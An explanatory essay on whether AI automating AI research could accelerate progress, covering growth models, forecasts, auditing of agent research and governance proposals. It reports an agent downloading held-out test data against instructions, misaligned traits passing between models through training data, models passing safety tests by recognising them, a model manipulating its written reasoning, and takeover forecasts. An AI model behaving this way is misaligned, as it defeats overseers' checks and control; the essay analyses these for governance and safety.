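The other part of the question is whether AI can find improvements faster than they get harder to find. Let A be software efficiency, meaning how much useful work an AI system gets out of a given amount of computation, and let E be research effort. A standard model from the economics of innovation is

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ · A^(−β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps. At λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. The real value is probably lower, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, as AgentRxiv's linked laboratories did. The exponent β describes how quickly the good ideas run out. At β = 0.5, each doubling of A means that the same effort produces growth only about 0.7 times as fast.

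While people do the research, E grows mainly through hiring. Now suppose AI does all of it on a fixed number of chips. When A doubles, those chips can do twice as much research, so E grows in proportion to A. Replacing E with A in the formula gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

Growth therefore accelerates only if λ is greater than β, or in other words if λ/β exceeds 1. In the following example, β is 0.5 and the first doubling of A takes 12 months:

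| | λ/β = 0.5 | λ/β = 1 | λ/β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 14.3 months | 12 months | 10.1 months |
| Third doubling | 17.0 months | 12 months | 8.5 months |
| Fourth doubling | 20.2 months | 12 months | 7.1 months |
| Ten doublings in total | 24.6 years | 10 years | 5.2 years |

In the last column, the doubling times shrink so quickly that A becomes infinite after a little over six years. No real system can improve without limit, so λ or β would have to change before then. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect "growth spurts" that end when AI has used up the improvements it is good at finding. For example, a kernel that already runs at half its maximum possible speed can become at most twice as fast.

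A ratio just above 1 would not feel like an explosion. At 1.07, with the same β, ten doublings would take nine years. Even with a ratio below 1, progress could jump before slowing down if AI suddenly supplied a hundred times as much research effort as people had.

### Estimates on both sides of 1

Researchers can estimate λ/β from the past. If A has grown at a steady rate, extra effort must have exactly offset the increasing difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of E equals β times the growth rate of A. That gives

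λ/β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of E)

Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year and research staff by about 2.4. In logarithms, that is 0.92 / 0.86, or 1.07. Tadepalli also collects earlier estimates of the same ratio:

| Kind of software | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, mainly the cost of running them (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
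| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision, a separate estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Several kinds of AI software | not given | 1–4 |

The last row is from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which concluded that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. The chess estimate is by Ege Erdil and colleagues, and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains why the ratio matters. Most of the ranges include 1, so the historical record does not settle whether automated research would accelerate. Research effort is also hard to measure. A company's staff numbers leave out the academic research it draws on. If academic effort has grown more slowly than company staff, the true ratio is higher than these estimates.

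The simple model oddly implies that enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli points out that, in the model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of the first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Both have to improve fast enough, because if only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks.

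Tadepalli estimates capability using METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes with 50% reliability. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Given how task lengths are distributed in METR's tests, each doubling would let AI take over about 60% of the work that people still do. On this evidence, capability is improving about 3.5 times as fast as an explosion requires, though the range is 0.6 to 8.2 times.

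When Tadepalli drew values at random from the plausible range of each input, both conditions held in 49% of draws. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, since the ranges are uncertain. The results on efficiency are more informative. Efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of draws, and better data on efficiency alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

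The capability estimate may be too optimistic. It assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon, and that length is what makes research tasks hard. The agents in the shadow evaluations could run experiments for days, but they missed flaws that a good researcher might notice in a minute.

### How much a better model has to help

Cunningham and colleagues state the condition in terms companies could measure. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. They calculate from past data on computation, efficiency and index scores that acceleration sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive.

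Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still unclear. Anthropic's research staff have since reported a fourfold gain, or about 9% for each of those 16 points (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is too high, so they conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself.

This conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. The 15% threshold assumes that software efficiency triples each year, but the analysis also cites an estimate of tenfold. Using that estimate and changing nothing else would lower the threshold to about 7%, and 9% would exceed it. Other evidence could raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computation used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than the calculation assumes,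 each unit of effort is achieving less.

The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the authors think the benefit per point is rising. If the staff's informal November figure of 12 is comparable with the earlier figure of four, the recent benefit exceeds 15% per point unless the models gained about eight points or more in between. Both figures are self-reports, so they are weak evidence that the threshold has been crossed, but they make it harder to be confident that it hasn't.

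A single good idea can make AI progress speed up, so acceleration alone doesn't show that AI is speeding up its own development. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI capability, and that the likely cause was reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People could have invented these models without help from AI.

### More researchers with the same chips

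So far, E has grown in proportion to the amount of AI labour. But an AI researcher needs chips both to think of ideas and to test them. If a laboratory's chips are already busy with experiments, more ideas may only lengthen the queue of experiments waiting to run.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how easily researchers can make up for a shortage of computation. With σ above 1, they can do so fairly well, for example by designing smaller and better experiments. With σ below 1, the scarcer input sets a limit. Suppose researchers account for a third of research costs and computation for the rest, a split close to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for training costs. Adding researchers without adding chips would multiply research effort as follows:

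| σ | 10 times as many researchers | 1,000 times as many researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 10 |
| 2.58 | 3.2 | about 170 |

The 2.2 figure roughly matches Cotra's view that research labour would have to speed up about tenfold to double the pace of progress. The condition for an explosion also gets stricter at σ = 1, because only a third of the growth in AI labour becomes growth in effort. The critical ratio falls to a third of λ/β, which lowers the highest central estimate from 1.89 to 0.63.

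*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee. A 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computation went with a 2.58% rise in computation per employee, which gives a σ of 2.58. This suggests that labour and computation can easily replace each other, and that an explosion is possible if λ/β is above 1.

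Their second calculation gave almost the opposite answer. It assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models, rather than raw computation. If computation becomes ten times cheaper while these models need 100 times more of it, each experiment costs ten times as much. On this assumption, the companies kept paying for experiments whose cost was rising faster than wages, rather than switching to a cheaper input, as one would expect if researchers are of little use without experiments. This version gives a σ of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Whitfill and Wu consider an explosion implausible if σ is below 1, because it would require improvements to keep making further improvements easier to find. In that case, human researchers could cause an explosion without AI.

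The data are not enough to show which of the two versions is right. They cover only 27 company-years and include no direct figures for research computation, which Whitfill and Wu assumed was always a third of training computation. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computation in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, which would make research computation nine times training computation. The assumed ratio could bias the result if the true ratio changed over the decade, but not if it was wrong by the same factor every year.

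Whether automated research would accelerate AI progress therefore depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) discusses ideas that pay off only at large scale, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. AI researchers limited to small experiments could discard such an idea because it looks useless. When Lyu and colleagues let agents replace full-size training runs with smaller ones, most of the agents did worse.

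However, a skilled researcher can learn more from the same amount of computation. In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computation as the best human experts. Whitfill and Wu's second calculation assumes that researchers do not get better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. If AI systems do, computing power would become less of a bottleneck, and data from before 2025 would not reflect that change.

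Even a tight compute bottleneck would not stop progress, because the number of chips is growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year. Companies can also spend the revenue from better AI on more chips. This feedback loop is slower than one that runs on software alone, because it requires building factories, data centres and power supplies.

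### What the forecasters disagree about

Published forecasts are hard to compare because they refer to different events. Cunningham and colleagues collected several older ones, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recorded newer ones. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) features Ege Erdil and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) features the head of the Alignment Research Center, who recently joined OpenAI's board.

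| Forecaster | Event | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, August 2025 | Effective compute (computation times software efficiency) grows three times as fast by 2029 | 8% |
| AI experts, August 2025 | The same | 20% |
| Jack Clark of Anthropic, May 2026 | By the end of 2028, an AI system can build its own successor without help | 60% |
| Erdil, November 2026 | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 | about 20% |
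| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | The same | over 50% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Within a year, superintelligence could overthrow the government, if nobody slows down | 1 in 3 |

Patel has also come to expect faster progress. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

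AI is not known for asking deep questions, but it solved a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics. Patel argues that this weakness matters even less in AI research, because companies want training methods that work and do not need a theory of why. Persistent researchers may be able to find many useful methods by combining known ideas. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

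The comparison with mathematics is good for work such as writing kernels, but a proof takes little computing power to check, while a new way of training large models may take a great many chips to test. Patel's forecast therefore depends on σ being fairly high, or on AI learning much more from each experiment. It also depends on newer models being better at inventing training methods than the agents in InnovationEval were.

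Erdil's 20% is lower, but he does not dismiss the idea, and Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed on more than expected. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. His earlier research gives reasons for caution, including the chess estimate, which puts λ/β below 1, and the possibility that a shortage of good data will hold models back.

*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers the point about data with a study of training from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better architectures did, but most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and computer-generated text. AI researchers can do this work without expertise in other subjects, and the agents in *ASI-Evolve* have already done some of it well. The answer is less convincing for skills such as managing a company, where useful feedback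 may take months and exist only outside the data centre.

People also disagree over whether AI that gets better at AI research gets better at everything else. Cindy Wu, a critic of Patel's essay, objects that someone has to define a score before AI can improve it, and that defining good measures is most of the work. Patel replies that a model's ability to predict unseen text is already a good measure, and that breakthroughs tend to spread. The transformer, for example, was designed for translation but turned out to be useful for many other tasks. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration limited to easily checked work, such as software and mathematics, is more likely in the near term than a general one. Christiano's forecast requires fairly broad abilities, but not necessarily experience of the outside world. Christiano argues that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could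 still be too capable for people to compete with or control.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects. For them, the key quantity is how quickly better AI changes what people and institutions do, rather than λ/β. Some evidence supports them. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Patel could be right about what AI can do by 2030 even if hospitals and schools change slowly. But slow adoption gives little protection against the outcome Christiano fears, because a system able to overthrow a government would not need firms to adopt it first.

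## Checking and governing AI that helps design AI

A shortage of chips could hold automated research back, and so could a shortage of people to check the results. Suppose a laboratory's agents finish N results a week, a share e of them are wrong, and a reviewer needs t hours to check one. With H hours of reviewing a week, the laboratory gets

useful results = min(N, H / t) × (1 − e)

For example, suppose agents produce 200 results, 20% of them wrong, and each result takes three hours to check. With 150 hours for reviewing, people can check 50 results and will find about 40 correct ones. Doubling the number of agents does not increase that number. Halving the error rate raises it to 45, while cutting the time per check to one hour raises it to 120.

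The laboratory could also use the other 150 results unchecked, since about 120 of them are right. But if an experiment builds on five unchecked results, the chance that all five are right is only 33% (0.8⁵). With five results that passed review, that chance rises to about 78%, even if reviewers catch only 80% of the errors. They would then pass 42 of their 50 results, including two wrong ones.

### Auditors that read the whole record

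Agents can do some of the checking. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system whose agents test one hypothesis per round. Between rounds, a scientist picks, edits or replaces the next hypothesis. The system saves every query, program and result. Separate audit agents can search this record, answer the scientist's questions about it and rerun analyses.

Queen and colleagues tested whether this helps people find mistakes by generating a paper from one of the system's projects and inserting errors that contradicted the code or logs. Eight reviewers had an hour to find them. Four had only the paper and the code and found an average of 0.25 inserted errors each. The other four also had the saved records and an audit agent, and found an average of 3.5 each.

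In a group of four, an average of 0.25 means that one person found one error. One more find would have halved the ratio from 14 to seven, so the exact ratio means little. The gap of 14 finds to one is still too large to dismiss. But the second group had both better records and an audit agent, and the experiment didn't separate their effects.

A second experiment suggests that the records greatly help an auditor detect false claims. Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from one of the system's projects, falsified 25 of them, and had GPT-5.6 Sol look for the false ones. With the records, it had an F1 score of 0.965, where 1 means flagging every false claim and no true one. Without them, it scored 0.268, which is worse than flagging all 50 claims (0.67). Scores were lower with messier records from other research systems. In one case, three auditors all missed that a report had dropped a warning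 about using the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. The evidence was available but scattered across several experiments.

The audit agents also found that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded held-out test data for a protein benchmark, despite an instruction not to. One of them identified the round in which this happened, and the researchers resumed from an earlier saved state with tighter controls.

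These checks only test whether a report matches its record. An accurate report of a badly chosen experiment would pass, and choosing experiments poorly was the agents' main weakness in the shadow evaluations. When an economist used DiscoveryAgent to study home insurance in Florida, the system repeatedly went from describing patterns to claiming causes, and the economist had to correct it between rounds. Audit agents make checking faster, but someone still needs to be able to tell whether a study is good.

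### How a flaw can reach the next model

A mistake in AI design can become part of a model that then works on the next one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that as AI systems do more of this work, each generation has more influence on its successor.

An error can pass from one AI model to the next through a grading program. Suppose an agent writes a program to grade answers during training, and a bug gives extra credit for confident wording. Any model trained with it will learn to sound confident. If that model later writes or reviews the next grading program, it may fail to flag the same error.

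An AI can also influence another model less visibly, through training data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) prompted a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything except the numbers, then trained a "student" on them, starting from the same model without the prompt. After training, the student named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%.

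Harmful traits spread in the same way. In another experiment, the teacher had started giving malicious answers after training on insecure code. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still gave harmful answers to about 10% of neutral questions. The rate was below 1% for students of normal teachers.

The effect occurred only when teacher and student shared a base model or had closely related ones. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano, for example, did not pass the trait to a Qwen model. The student also had to train on the numbers, since reading them in a prompt had no effect. The base model probably matters because training a model to imitate a near-copy of itself moves its weights towards the copy's weights, whatever the text is about.

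Training the next base model from scratch would therefore probably break this link, but repeatedly retraining the same base model on its own output, as Multi-Agent Self-Supervision does, would not. Reading the data more carefully wouldn't help, because the numbers look normal. Using a different base model to generate the data would be a better precaution. None of these steps protects against the faulty grading program, which affects any model that trains with it.

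### Whether alignment research would speed up too

Automated research could also help with alignment, the work of making AI systems follow human intentions and values. Kahn reports that some people hope self-improving AI will find new ways to do this, while many safety experts doubt that alignment would keep pace with other abilities. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI considers the need for defensive systems the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly, but he also wrote that no laboratory has solved alignment well enough to continue at full speed for much longer.

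Some evidence supports the hopeful view, since agents have already beaten human results on weak-to-strong supervision. But results on that problem can be scored, and it is much harder to score whether a model would behave well if it had the power to do harm and thought nobody was watching. A model that recognises the test can pass it without being safe. One of the main checks beyond observing a model's behaviour is to read the reasoning it writes as it works. Pachocki warned that this is becoming less reliable, because GPT-6 Astra can manipulate its written reasoning and newer models can do some complex tasks without writing any.

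If alignment research is harder to score than capability research, agents will probably speed it up less. Suppose that, at the old pace, a new level of capability needs three years of research, and making it safe needs three years of alignment research done in parallel. If agents make the capability research three times as fast and the alignment research 1.5 times as fast, the capability arrives after one year with half of the alignment work done. The company could close the gap by at least doubling its effort on alignment or by slowing the capability research.

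### What companies could disclose

Outsiders can't judge that balance without information from inside the companies. In its primer, AISI describes evidence that would help governments and the public follow the automation of AI research, and warns that progress could become too fast for people to measure capabilities, assess risks and test safeguards in time. AISI wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not seek to mandate requirements, so it would leave publication of this evidence voluntary. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, wants Congress to require transparency about how companies manage the risks of automated research, along with incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. It also recommends at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing.

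Anthropic has published measures of the share of research that Claude leads, how well the company oversees its agents' actions, and how it divides its computing power. A measure of oversight can show how many actions reviewers checked without showing how many mistakes they missed. Companies could estimate the number of missed mistakes by planting known errors, as the DiscoveryAgent researchers did.

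Disclosure also excludes trade secrets, such as the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment. METR kept the right to disclose the removal and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material, so readers at least know which conclusions they have to take on trust.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of a company's computing power that goes to making models more capable, with independent auditors verifying how the company uses it. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for this and 4% for other research, including safety. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. The cap limits how much computation researchers use, but not how efficiently they use it. If agents learn to get the same result from half as many chips, a 15% share would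 produce as much as 30% did before. Auditors would also have to decide how to classify research that makes a model both safer and more capable.

### Withholding help, and waiting

Anthropic has limited how much the public version of Claude helps AI developers. *How much has discovery accelerated?* quotes the company's documentation for Claude Fable 5, which says the model gives less effective help with requests aimed at frontier model development, such as building pretraining systems or designing AI chips. This may slow competitors and people who misuse the model, but it does not restrict research inside Anthropic or research that uses other companies' models. The limits were hidden from users at first, which could mislead outside testers, but Anthropic later made them visible.

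Anthropic's newer rule applies to its own research and requires the company to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer. Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

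The effect depends on how much better the new model is. If it makes research r times as fast as the old model did, and researchers use the old one for w days first, the next model arrives later by

delay = w × (1 − 1/r)

as long as the wait ends before the next model is finished. With r = 1.3, a 14-day wait costs about three days and a 90-day wait about three weeks. For a model that doubles the speed of research, the figures are 7 and 45 days. The rule thus has little effect on gradual progress and more on sudden jumps, which is a sensible property for a safeguard against runaway improvement. The main benefit of 14 days is probably the time for testing, provided that the company uses it and acts on what it finds.

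A waiting period specifies only how long a company waits, and it requires a definition of a new model. A company that improved one model through small weekly updates might never trigger it. Anthropic also put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said this was mainly to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

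### A limit based on predicting text

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grows and as people become more capable.

Pachocki suggested basing such limits on perplexity, together with other measurements. Companies would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a set milestone. Perplexity describes how well a base model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n tokens that actually come next, then

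perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three tokens, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity is better. Unlike a cap on computation, perplexity reflects improvements in training methods. A METR employee mentions this advantage in a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

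In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal and published the company's figures, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. Companies measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Kaplan expects that a limit would push companies to get more out of that stage, which has its own alignment problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which were about equally good at predicting text but had capability scores of 127 and 149.

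Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that assigns zero probability to every token containing the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this trick but might miss subtler ones.

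Companies could also keep discovering better training methods while the limit held, then use them all at once when it was lifted or somebody broke it. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, because a delay has value even if progress partly catches up afterwards, and they also want to limit research on training methods. Their most serious doubt is that today's base models may already be good enough for later training alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, in which case a limit on perplexity would come too late to prevent it.

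Perplexity is also an odd measure of capability "relative to people", because language models have predicted text better than people for years, even when they could do very little research.

### Limits in law

These commitments are all voluntary, and a company that keeps them may lose ground to one that doesn't. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) therefore outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Inside evaluators could see models and experiments that never become public. Their value would depend on what they are allowed to report, as METR's redactions show.

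The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It would also put government evaluators inside AI companies. A separate bill, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A rule about release does not stop a company from using an unreleased model to build its successor.

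A limit on growth covers the right quantity but is hard to enforce because growth is hard to measure. METR's figures for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the analysis. If the law allowed 1.5 times the earlier pace, the company and the regulator could each cite an analysis that supported their side.

Most of the draft's measures would also take 18 months to start. If AI's time horizon kept doubling every 131 days, it would grow about 18-fold in that time.
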